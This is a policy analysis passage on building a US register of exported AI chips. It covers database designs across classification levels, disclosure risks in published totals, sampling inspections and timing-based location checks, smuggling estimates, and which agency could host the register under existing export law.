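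The government already sends applications from CUESS to USXPORTS, so it has at least one path for moving license data to a classified system. GAO does not describe the equipment, so it is unclear whether that path could carry a whole register.

### Everything on a classified network

BIS could copy all the licenses, export filings and company reports to a classified network every night and calculate every total there. The obvious host would be USXPORTS, which the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) runs. DTSA's *USXPORTS, Defense Patent Application Review System (DPARS), and Foreign Visits System (FVS)* describes private network systems that serve over 200 outside locations, including offices of Commerce, State, Energy and Homeland Security. That figure covers all the systems together, so some of those offices may not use USXPORTS.

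Cleared officials would have the ledger and the reports on buyers in one place. An analyst who knew about the hidden subsidiary could add its 6,000 chips to the parent's 150,000 without moving any data. Foreign customs records could go there too.

A classified system would be less convenient for BIS's licensing officers because they work in CUESS. Each would need a clearance and access to a classified terminal, or would have to ask someone else for the total. The unclassified entries would remain unclassified on the new system, and the order requires agencies to mark which parts of a document are classified. Even so, someone would have to review each answer before sending it to an unclassified system.

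Corrections would pass easily only from the unclassified network to the classified one. If an exporter canceled a filing in AES, the next nightly copy would reverse the shipment in the register. But if a Defense analyst noticed that an entry for 1,250 chips was really for 1,250 servers, a written correction from the classified network would have to go through review, even though the mistake isn't secret. The analyst might do better to phone BIS and ask it to correct the original record.

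The design depends heavily on USXPORTS, and a register kept only there would be unavailable during outages. Agencies may also refuse to take part. A former chair of the Operating Committee recalls on Export Law Blog that cooperation on an earlier plan broke down when Commerce, State and Energy realized they would have to give up their own systems for USXPORTS. This is one participant's account, but BIS's continued use of CUESS is consistent with it.

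### An unclassified ledger with classified notes

BIS could instead keep the ledger on an unclassified system and copy it to a classified network every night. Analysts there would attach classified notes to individual entries and calculate adjusted totals. Only totals that a reviewer had approved would return to the unclassified system.

When classified information is a small part of an otherwise unclassified document, the executive order requires officials to put it in a classified addendum whenever practicable. The register would apply the same idea to a database.

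Most users would see the parts of the unclassified ledger that their roles allow. Reviewers at Defense, Energy and State would see the copy on the classified system and the notes that their work required. Staff would make corrections in the unclassified ledger, and the corrections would reach the classified system with the next copy. Each note would refer to an entry's permanent number, so it would stay linked to that entry after a correction.

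An analyst who found an error through intelligence could record it in a note but couldn't change the unclassified ledger. BIS might still find the same error in an unclassified document, such as a packing list. It would need an ordinary reason to request the document, because a sudden correction could reveal that the government had another source.

The main weakness is that even an approved total can disclose too much to an official who knows the unclassified one. If a reviewer sent down a total of 156,000 chips, an official who could see the unclassified total of 150,000 would learn that the classified records added 6,000. If only one company in the ledger held 6,000 chips, the official could guess that the parent was suspected of owning it.

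### Separate databases that answer joint queries

Agencies could also leave the records where they are and combine only the query results. To calculate how much of a license remained, software would query CUESS for the authorized quantity and AES for the shipped quantity, then subtract. Both systems are unclassified, so these queries would need no cross-domain transfer.

Adding classified records makes cumulative exports harder to track. A query from the unclassified network would need a review before it entered the classified network, and the answer would need another before it came back. If an analyst on the classified network searched the Automated Export System (AES) for a company by name, the search could reveal that the government was interested in that company.

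Encryption can hide the question. Suppose Defense has a secret list of companies that it suspects of being Chinese-owned, and BIS has the number of chips each company has received:

| Company | Chips received (BIS) | On the secret list? (Defense) | Chips counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 |
| C | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| **Total** | | | **9,000** |

Defense encrypts each 0 and 1 so that only it can decrypt them and every encrypted mark looks different. Some types of encryption allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so BIS can multiply each mark by the company's chip count and add up the results without decrypting anything. BIS sends back one encrypted number, which Defense decrypts to get 9,000. BIS doesn't learn which companies are on the list, and Defense doesn't learn how many chips each one has.

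BIS would need proof that every hidden mark was a 0 or a 1. If Defense entered 1 for company B and 100,000 for company C, the answer would be 6,000 + 300,000,000 = 300,006,000, and Defense could read both companies' quantities from it. Cryptographic methods can provide that proof without revealing the marks.

The encrypted list would still be Secret information on an unclassified network, so security officials would have to approve the encryption for that use. BIS could avoid this problem by copying its chip counts to Defense's classified network, but then Defense could compute the total without encrypted computation. Within the US government, encrypted computation therefore adds little unless BIS objects to sharing its counts.

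It could be more useful between governments. Suppose Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore each know how many chips a company has installed on their territory but don't want to disclose their figures. Each splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it:

| Government | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 7,000 | −4,000 | 9,000 | 12,000 |
| Malaysia | 1,000 | 6,000 | −2,000 | 5,000 |
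| Singapore | −5,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| **Sum** | **3,000** | **4,000** | **13,000** | **20,000** |

Taiwan collects all the first parts, Malaysia the second and Singapore the third. Each announces only the sum of the parts it collected, and the three sums add up to 20,000. A real system would draw the parts from a much larger range. Two of the governments together could still work out the third's figure by subtracting their own figures from the total.

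Corrections would take effect as soon as each owner fixed its own records. But nobody could reproduce an old answer unless every owner kept past versions. Mistakes would also be hard to find, since no one could compare the entries. If Malaysia counted 625 eight-chip servers as 625 chips, the total would be 15,625, and the other two governments would see nothing wrong. Replacement licenses would cause similar errors.

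### An entry that reads differently at two levels

Computer scientists have long studied databases whose users have different clearances. Under the usual rule, people can read data at their own level and below, and programs can't write classified data to a lower level. One entry may therefore need several versions, an arrangement called polyinstantiation. The entry for the suspected subsidiary could look like this:

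| Field | Unclassified version | Secret version |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| End user | The subsidiary | The subsidiary |
| Corporate parent | None known | The parent company (suspected) |
| Source | AES filing | AES filing and a BIS report |

Writing "restricted" in the unclassified parent field would reveal to every user that the company has a secret owner. "None known" is accurate as long as it means that unclassified sources show no parent. Some database designs allow a deliberately false value, called a cover story, but this could mislead officials who use the field to decide on licenses.

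Software has to count only one version of each entry, normally the most highly classified one the user may read. If it counted both, the subsidiary would appear to have 12,000 chips. The Secret version should store only the fields that differ. If the exporter later corrected the quantity to 5,500, a complete Secret copy would still show 6,000, while a Secret version that stored only the parent would use the corrected quantity from the unclassified entry.

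Sometimes the classified entry comes first. Suppose analysts learn from intelligence in June about a 3,000-chip shipment that the exporter reports in July. The unclassified database should accept the report, because rejecting it as a duplicate would reveal to its staff that a hidden entry existed. The analysts should then link the two entries on the classified side. Until they do, the classified total will be 3,000 chips too high.

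Suppose the parent applies for another 4,000 chips and faces a limit of 155,000. An official using the unclassified ledger would calculate a total of 154,000, which is under the limit. With the subsidiary included, the total would be 160,000. If officials on the classified side replied that the application exceeded the limit, the first official could infer that the parent had more than 1,000 hidden chips.

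BIS could reduce this risk by sending every application above a certain size to reviewers on the classified network and having them return only a recommendation. Reviewers recommend denial for many reasons, so that recommendation would reveal less than a reply about the limit. BIS would have to include buyers it didn't suspect, or the referral itself would reveal its suspicion. This arrangement would fit the present referral process.

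### What a published total gives away

The public can't see the entries but can compare one published total with the next. Suppose that each month BIS publishes the total number of chips shipped to a country so far, and the total rises from 52,000 to 60,000. If the country has one known buyer, anyone can tell that the buyer received 8,000 chips that month. If it has only two, each could work out the other's purchases by subtracting its own.

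Publishing the chip count and total TPP together would reveal even more. Suppose the 8,000 chips were a mix of H200s and MI325Xs, and the country's total TPP rose by 136.83 million. If all 8,000 had been H200s, the increase would have been 126.656 million. Dividing the extra 10.174 million by the 5,087 TPP difference between the two chips gives 2,000 MI325Xs, so Nvidia could learn exactly how many chips AMD had sold.

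BIS could withhold a country's total when too few companies there received chips, for example fewer than three. It would sometimes have to withhold a second country's total as well. If BIS published a regional total of 90,000 chips and totals of 20,000 and 10,000 for two of the region's three countries, a reader could work out that the third received 60,000. Users would lose the most information where sales are concentrated, since a country with one very large buyer might never have a public total.

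Rounding would keep some information available. Rounded to the nearest 10,000, the two totals would be 50,000 and 60,000, and the real increase could be anything from 1 to 19,999 chips. Rounded to the nearest 25,000, both would be 50,000, which would hide the sale. But the real total could then be anywhere from 37,500 to 62,499, so a reader couldn't tell whether the country had exceeded a cap such as the AI Diffusion Rule's 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H200s. BIS should add up the exact figures before rounding. Otherwise, ten countries with 4,000 chips each would all round to zero, and their combined total would be zero instead of 40,000.

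Publishing less often helps hide individual sales when there are several in each period. If a country received 8,000, 5,000 and 7,000 chips in three months, a quarterly figure would show only an increase of 20,000. But if the 8,000 chips were the quarter's only shipment, the quarterly figure would disclose the sale. Delaying publication by six months wouldn't hide the number either, but it would make the information less useful to competitors and to anyone watching for a sudden increase.

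Earlier releases limit what BIS can withhold later. The authorized total for China on May 11, 2026, is now public, so if BIS published a new total of 904,868, anyone could calculate that it had approved another 25,000 chips. A reduced total could likewise reveal a canceled shipment. Staff would have to check each new figure against everything already published. Under the executive order, an agency can reclassify information after an authorized release only if its head approves in writing and the agency can reasonably recover the information, which is hardly possible once newspapers have printed it.

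Someone also has to approve each release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules allow either the Secretary of Commerce or the Under Secretary who heads the bureau to make information about license applications public. If one of them gave standing approval for totals that met fixed criteria, staff could refer only the exceptions.

### Which design fits the current systems

The unclassified ledger with classified notes fits best, because BIS can already calculate most totals from unclassified records. Access could work as follows (this is a proposal):

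| User | What they could see |
|---|---|
| Exporter | Its own licenses, shipments and balances |
| BIS licensing officer | Unclassified entries and totals for the buyers in assigned applications |
| Register staff | Every unclassified entry, with a log of each search |
| Cleared reviewer at Defense, Energy or State | A copy of the ledger, and the notes on buyers in assigned applications |
| Small cleared team | Every entry and note |
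| Public | Rounded totals, published after a delay |

The choice depends first on the complete ledger staying unclassified. That seems likely, because CUESS already contains all the licenses together, and the register would add shipment and ownership data from other unclassified sources. But if officials decided that the combined ledger revealed something that met the standard in section 1.7(e), they would have to move it to the classified network.

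This design also assumes that few entries would have classified notes. If analysts had notes on half the buyers, the unclassified totals would be too unreliable for licensing decisions, and the fully classified design would be simpler. Defense would also have to accept a nightly copy of the ledger. If it refused, BIS could still run the unclassified part, but reviewers would have to add the classified information by hand.

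According to Congress Docket's summary, a House bill, H.R. 4920, would have BIS replace its main computer systems with a single environment and add tools for combining and analyzing trade data, if Congress provided the money. BIS could then build the ledger into the new system, but it would still need a link to the classified network for the notes.

Joint queries would suit partner governments that refused to share their records. BIS could show their answers beside its own totals but shouldn't add the two together, because without seeing those records it couldn't tell which chips both sides had counted.

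## Checking the register against the chips themselves

Most entries in a register come from what companies declare, so its totals could be wrong even if every entry is added correctly. The register may list chips that have left their recorded location, or omit chips that are there. Officials can measure these errors only by comparing the entries with actual chips.

Import records can far exceed the number of chips found on site, as they did for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, quotes an investigation that found Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023. When Nvidia cataloged the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. A register based on import records would have shown 58 percent more chips than Nvidia found. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, since some chips may have been in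 storage, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none went to China.

### What inspectors compare

BIS carries out two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-license check, officials verify the information on an application, usually before the buyer has any chips to count. In a post-shipment verification, they visit the recipient to see whether it is using the goods as the license allows. Officials can check the quantities in a register only during these later visits.

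BIS completed 1,509 checks of all kinds in 62 countries in fiscal year 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Newer figures are scarce. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, covers only fiscal years 2022 and 2023. It found 2,988 checks for the two years in BIS's tracking database, which implies about 1,480 in 2022. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023) reports more than 1,100 for 2022. The 2022 figures may differ because the periods don't match exactly or because the database includes checks that BIS opened but didn't finish.

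Avellar and Grunewald propose that a chip owner send inspectors an inventory with serial numbers and a map of the server racks before a visit. The inspectors would count the chips, compare the total with BIS's records, and look for a random sample of the serial numbers. Export filings leave out later resales and scrapping, so a site with an honest owner could seem to have too few chips. The register's entries for those events would give inspectors a more accurate total to compare with their count.

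Inspectors should not only match labels to a list but also check that the equipment works and, where possible, verify each chip's identity using the cryptographic key stored inside it. A 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro alleges that they used dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

After the visit, the inspector recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the user is complying with the rules, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the inspector couldn't complete the check, for example because the company refused access.

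### How many chips to check

Suppose 1 percent of the chips in a register are missing, and officials check chips from it at random. Each check has a 99 percent chance of finding the chip in place, so the chance that none of *n* checks finds a missing chip is 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5 percent at 299 checks, so 299 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

| Share of chips missing | Random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
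|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 10 percent | 29 |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the register. Whether it lists 100,000 chips or 1 million, officials could check about 299 and, if all were in place, be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent were missing. In a register of 100,000, almost 1,000 chips could still be missing.

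Random checks can also measure the register's error. If officials checked 300 of 100,000 chips and couldn't find six, their best estimate would be that 2 percent, or 2,000 chips, were missing. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be from about 700 to 4,300.

Choosing 299 chips at one site would not work, because missing chips tend to come from the same place. Suppose 100 data centers have 1,000 chips each, and one of them has sold all its chips to smugglers. Inspectors who visited one site at random would have a 1 percent chance of choosing the right one, however many chips they counted there. They would have to visit 95 sites for a 95 percent chance. Choosing the 299 chips at random from the whole register would also give them about a 95 percent chance, but they would probably still have to visit about 95 sites to check those chips.

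### Why BIS's checks are not a random sample

BIS specialists choose whom to visit by searching shipping and license records for suspicious buyers, which is appropriate for an enforcement agency. The auditors found that the specialists' methods varied, with one looking at shipments from the past 12 months and another going back five years. The specialists also did not keep records of the analysis behind their choices.

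The audit counted 676 checks that mainly concerned Russia and Belarus. Inspectors rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS argued that the checks were effective because almost 20 percent were not favorable. The checks did find problems, but the figure can't be used to estimate how many exports were diverted, because BIS was checking buyers it had reason to suspect. The share with signs of a violation is also uncertain, ranging from 5.6 percent if none of the unverified cases were violations to 19.5 percent if all of them were.

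Other enforcement data has the same limitation. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location trackers in chip shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. The results could help prosecutors, but officials could learn little from them about ordinary shipments.

Limited access can make violations look rarer than they are. BIS needs the host government's cooperation to carry out a check, and companies with something to hide have the most reason to delay. Under a policy BIS set in October 2022, if a government doesn't allow a check within 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which brings extra restrictions. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the stricter Entity List. Kurland (2024) told a Senate committee that BIS added 63 parties to the Unverified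 List in 2023, including 31 in China that had failed to schedule checks on time.

The deadline seems to have helped. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reports the total about 15 months after the change. Those checks covered all controlled goods. Even 130 checks of randomly chosen AI chips would have had only a 73 percent chance of finding a missing chip if 1 percent were missing.

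BIS could reserve some checks for chips chosen at random and use the rest to follow up suspicions, but it would have to report the two sets of results separately. The auditors recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary target would push staff to rush. The sampling calculation gives a target that isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't solve the staffing problem. During the audit period, BIS had 11 export control officers abroad, who did most of the checks for every kind of controlled good.

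### What a chip's response can show

Location verification could check many more chips without a visit. In the most developed approach, a "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. The signature identifies the chip, and the round-trip time limits how far it can be from the server.

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be there. A reply after 25 milliseconds would allow a distance of up to 2,500 kilometers, so the chip could be in China, but it could also be in Malaysia on a slow connection.

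*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes this method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't send a signal faster than light. Software that assumes ordinary internet speeds gives a more precise answer but weakens the method, because a chip with an unusually fast connection would then look too close. Avellar and Grunewald add that someone who took control of a landmark server could falsify its measurements.

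Timing a chip's reply is precise enough to show that the chip is outside China, but often not precise enough to confirm the country listed in a register. The Malaysian state of Johor borders Singapore, and Hong Kong borders Shenzhen, so timing accurate to a few milliseconds can't tell them apart. That matters for the H200s that Chinese companies reportedly had to keep outside the mainland. A reply also doesn't show who owns or rents the chip, or what it is being used for.

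A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or still in its box. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method can't detect diversion during shipping or storage, because a chip can respond only after someone installs it and connects it to a network. Officials also need to know which chips should respond, which is one reason the IAPS study recommends combining the method with a central registry.

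Nvidia has built location-verification software that customers can choose to install, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia expects to offer it first on its Blackwell chips, and was still looking at support for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Smugglers are unlikely to install optional software, so it would mostly help honest owners prove where their chips are. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification.

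### The two 2026 studies

Two studies from 2026 compare location verification with the alternatives. In one, first published by IAPS in August, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the timing method would cost under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. That is close to the $11 million a year that CNAS estimated in 2023 for a registry with inspections, but the timing method could test every connected chip, while inspectors could see only a sample.

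Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar conclusion in a report that Feldgoise discussed in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). They judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and the timing method meet all four criteria. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method. Feldgoise still says the timing method has serious limitations, and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

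Researchers disagree about asking owners to send in chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or other office. They rate the method highly effective. It would suit the 299-chip sample well, because nobody would have to visit 95 sites. CSET researchers think mail-in inspections are not secure enough. A short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country, but staff would still need the skill to tell a genuine chip from a relabeled one. A small trial in which technicians tested every returned chip's cryptographic key would help settle the question.

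Neither study claims that these methods could withstand a determined government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that they don't need to be tamper-proof as long as they reveal tampering, a principle nuclear inspectors also rely on. In a register, a chip with signs of tampering would count as a failed check.

### The estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips

Tavenner writes that, by one estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. She doesn't name the source, but the closest match is Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Epoch AI's report also cites an estimate of 452,000 by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, but that number is in "H100 equivalents", which convert each chip to the performance of an Nvidia H100. Zakaria estimated 378,000 actual chips.

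Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 157,000. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggled chips are detected. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use these sellers.

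The assumption about what share of smuggled chips is detected matters most. Without the reduction for false allegations, 157,000 known chips would imply about 196,000 smuggled chips if 80 percent come to light, and 1.57 million if only 10 percent do. Epoch AI says the evidence isn't good enough to choose between these rates with confidence. The second estimate gives a broadly similar total from different data, which provides some support, but it relies on journalists' guesses about how many sellers there are and how much they sell.

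Nvidia disputes that smuggling is significant. In The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), a spokesperson says that the diversion in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent". Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled computing power makes up about 3 percent of the world's total. The two figures are not directly comparable, because court cases cover only the diversion that investigators have found.

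Customs data gives some independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules about where goods come from, so the gap is mainly a reason to inspect Malaysian sites.

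### Smuggled chips that a register would miss

A register would contain some smuggled chips and miss others, depending on how they left the legal market.

| What happened to the chips | What the register would show | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A company exported them legally to Malaysia, and someone later moved them to China | Chips in Malaysia | An inspection or a location check |
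| A front company bought them under a license | Chips under the front company's name | Research into its owners |
| Someone bought them in the United States and smuggled them out | No export | Serial numbers on chips that police seize |
| They left before the register began | Nothing, unless it has an opening balance | Sellers' old records |

The 299-chip sample can reveal problems only with chips that the register lists. To estimate how many chips the register leaves out, officials would have to find chips first and then look them up. If inspectors copied 300 serial numbers at random from racks in Malaysian data centers and found only 285 in the register, they could estimate that it was missing about 5 percent of the chips at those sites.

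This still wouldn't cover sites that nobody has declared. Avellar and Grunewald cite Iraq, where international inspectors relied heavily on visits to known nuclear facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons program before the early 1990s. Chips are sometimes found by other means. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs, including 32 B300s, on internet addresses that appeared to be in China. Their owners had left monitoring software open to the public, which exposed a unique identifier for each chip. Lava cautioned that the addresses may not show where the chips are and that it hadn't established any violation. If a register held the same identifiers, officials could look up who first bought the chips.

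### Recording a failed check

A failed check should change the register only as far as the evidence allows. Suppose the register shows 10,000 H200s at a Malaysian company, and inspectors find 9,200. The company proves that it scrapped 100, which leaves 700 unexplained. Investigators later find that 500 of the 700 are in China.

| What officials learn | Chips abroad | In Malaysia | In China |
|---|---|---|---|
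| Before the check | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| The company scrapped 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Inspectors can't find another 700 | 9,200 to 9,900 | 9,200 to 9,900 | 0 to 700 |
| 500 of the 700 are in China | 9,700 to 9,900 | 9,200 to 9,400 | 500 to 700 |

Staff would enter the 100 scrapped chips under the existing status "destroyed". The 700 need a new status, "unaccounted for", because the register has no way to record that nobody knows what happened to them. They may be in China, or the company may have scrapped them without keeping proof or sold them to a neighbor. CNAS (2025) proposes a duty to report changes of ownership, which would make it easier to rule out honest sales. When investigators locate the 500 chips, staff would enter a transfer to China and date it as a range, from the last check when the chips were present to the check when they were missing.

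Hardware failures probably account for fewer missing chips than CNAS's failure rate of 5 percent a year suggests. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing center where staff replaced only about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year instead of 500, so 700 missing chips would be hard to explain as breakdowns. Commercial data centers may use their chips more heavily, so BIS would need failure data from them too.

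An unverified rating is different because the inspector hasn't counted anything. Staff should keep the 10,000 chips in the total but mark them as unconfirmed. Recording them as missing would punish a company for its government's delays, but a company that refused a visit shouldn't get credit for having the chips.

An estimate from a random sample, like a smuggling estimate, shouldn't be entered in the register. If officials couldn't find six of 300 sampled chips, they would mark those six as unaccounted for. They would print the resulting estimate of 2,000 missing chips beside the register's total, because they couldn't say which other chips were missing.

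The results would also have to reach the register quickly. In the Russia and Belarus audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 94 unverified checks and found that in 38 of them, staff took more than a year to add the company to an internal watch list or never added it. BIS uses that list to flag license applicants for closer review, so a company that had not let inspectors in could have applied for more goods without triggering a warning. The database also lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence for 111 of the 157 checks that the auditors examined closely. If inspectors entered the serial numbers they looked for and how many they found directly into the register, a licensing officer could see the result before approving the company's next order.

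## Who would run the register, and under what law

A register can change licensing decisions only if some agency is responsible for it and can make companies correct their reports. The US government already runs similar registers for nuclear material, radioactive sources and controlled drugs, and auditors have found different weaknesses in each.

### Three registers that already exist

The Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS) records uranium, plutonium and similar materials. The Energy Department shares it with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear facilities. The NRC also runs the National Source Tracking System, which tracks individual high-risk radioactive sources, such as those in some cancer-treatment machines, by serial number. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) uses the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System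 (ARCOS) to record shipments of opioids and other tightly controlled drugs.

| Register | Who reports | Deadline | How errors get fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMMSS | The facility that ships the material and the one that receives it | Shipper: next working day. Receiver: 10 days after arrival | Facilities take physical inventories and have 30 days to resolve a discrepancy that the NRC raises |
| National Source Tracking System | Manufacturers and licensed users, including both sides of a transfer | Next business day | Users compare their inventory with the register every January and have five business days to correct an error they find |
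| ARCOS | Drug manufacturers and distributors | The 15th of the month after each quarter | DEA returns records that fail its checks to the company |

The Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS) is the closest model for a chip register because two agencies share it and both the sender and the receiver report each transfer. If a seller reported sending 10,000 chips and the data center reported receiving 9,200, staff would see the gap within days, without sending an inspector. The Automated Export System (AES) receives reports only from the exporter's side.

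The nuclear totals were unreliable even with reports from both sides. In 2009 the Energy Department's inspector general found that the department couldn't accurately account for government-owned material at 15 of the 40 US facilities whose records were examined. Accounting was weaker abroad. GAO reported in 2011 that US agencies couldn't fully account for American nuclear material overseas, partly because the cooperation agreements didn't require partner governments to report on it systematically. When the agencies tried to locate highly enriched uranium overseas in 1993, they could verify the location of only 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms, about 7 percent. A chip register would face the same problem, and chips change hands far more often than enriched uranium.

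The source tracking system covers only the two most dangerous categories of radioactive source. In 2016 GAO reported that its investigators had used a fake company to get a license, then secured commitments to buy several sources from the next category down. Together the sources would have been dangerous enough to track, but no single purchase was. An exemption for orders of eight or fewer chips would let buyers accumulate untracked chips in the same way.

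DEA made too little use of the data in ARCOS. A House committee found in 2018 that distributors had sent 20.8 million opioid pills over about a decade to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of about 2,900 people, or roughly 7,000 pills per resident. The distributors had been reporting their shipments to DEA. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that DEA had been slow to respond to the opioid crisis and hadn't used its data systems effectively. DEA had also raised the national production quota for oxycodone by about 400 percent between 2002 and 2013. GAO reported in 2020 that the agency still did little proactive analysis of the data companies sent it.

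Distributors also couldn't see what their competitors were selling to the same pharmacy. A 2018 law made DEA tell them how many suppliers each pharmacy had and how many opioids it bought in total, without naming the suppliers. BIS could do something similar for chips. A seller considering an order for 5,000 H200s would learn that the buyer had already received 70,000 chips from other companies. But with only two large suppliers in the market, Nvidia would know that most of those came from AMD.

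### Choosing a host

No agency has everything the register needs.

| Host | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Has the licenses and can order exporters to report | Would be keeping the record of its own decisions |
| Defense, through USXPORTS | Has cleared staff and classified evidence about buyers | Lacks applications that BIS didn't refer, and has no general power over chip exporters |
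| Census Bureau or CBP | Run AES and have long experience with trade data | See few shipments that go directly from Taiwan to another country |
| Joint office | Agencies would agree on access and definitions in advance | Needs a lead agency, a budget and continued cooperation |

Census would be the most neutral choice, since it has no role in deciding licenses. But it collects data mainly to produce statistics, and its staff would have to learn to interpret license conditions, replacements and ownership links. CBP has more enforcement experience, but its officers work at US ports, and many chips never pass through one.

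The Defense Department's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) runs USXPORTS, reviews export applications and can recommend denial, so exporters might suspect it of using the totals to argue against sales. Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures* describes new reporting requirements for DTSA in the Senate committee's defense bill. Those requirements would give Congress more information about DTSA's work but would not let DTSA collect sales records from Nvidia.

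The intelligence agencies could also run the register. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, ask whether these agencies are now in the best position to make enforcement credible, because the controls increasingly depend on detailed and timely information. The agencies could help most with finding hidden owners and diverted chips. But if they ran the register, they would probably put it on a classified network, where licensing officers couldn't easily use it.

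BIS should probably run the register under a written agreement with Defense, Energy, State, Census and CBP. The agreement would settle who can see which entries, how quickly agencies must answer questions and who decides when two records conflict. Energy could contribute its experience with NMMSS. Another body, such as the Commerce Department's inspector general, should recount a sample of licenses every year, because BIS would have little incentive to publicize a total showing that it had let a buyer exceed a limit.

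A joint office could do the same work with more independence. One precedent is the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which President Obama created by executive order in 2010 and placed in the Department of Homeland Security. Funding may be the main difficulty, because annual spending laws have long barred agencies from jointly financing interagency boards and similar groups without specific approval from Congress. One department would probably have to pay for most of the office.

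### What BIS can already require

BIS could build most of the register without a new law. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department attach conditions to licenses, obtain information from US and foreign persons, require advance notice of some exports, and require companies to identify controlled items where feasible. That last power is a plausible basis for requiring serial numbers.

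License conditions are the quickest tool. BIS could require each new licensee to report the number of chips delivered, their serial numbers and any later transfer, and could require, as a term of the sale, that the foreign buyer agree to do the same. Members of Tang and Tran's working group generally thought it "quite doable" in principle to require screened users, approved locations and auditable compliance for chips sent to overseas data centers.

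BIS would need a regulation to collect data on exports made without a license. It can require regular data this way, as it does with the monthly reports under the November 2026 rule. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that puts a standard set of questions to ten or more people or companies normally has to take public comment and then get approval from the White House budget office. BIS would also have to work with Census and CBP to add a chip-count field to AES.

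These powers are weaker when no new export is involved. BIS can ask a Malaysian data center about chips it bought lawfully without a license in 2025, but it has less leverage if the owner plans no further purchases. Chips that never leave the United States are mostly outside export law, so BIS would have to rely on exporters for the US sales figures in the 50 percent test.

Congress would also have to act to make the register mandatory. BIS could create one by regulation, but a later administration could drop it, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule. A law could also fund the register and specify which committees receive the totals. For cloud computing, the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce license remote access where use of the equipment could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb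 AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The November rule instead applies to the chips and the data centers that house them.

### The Chip Security Act

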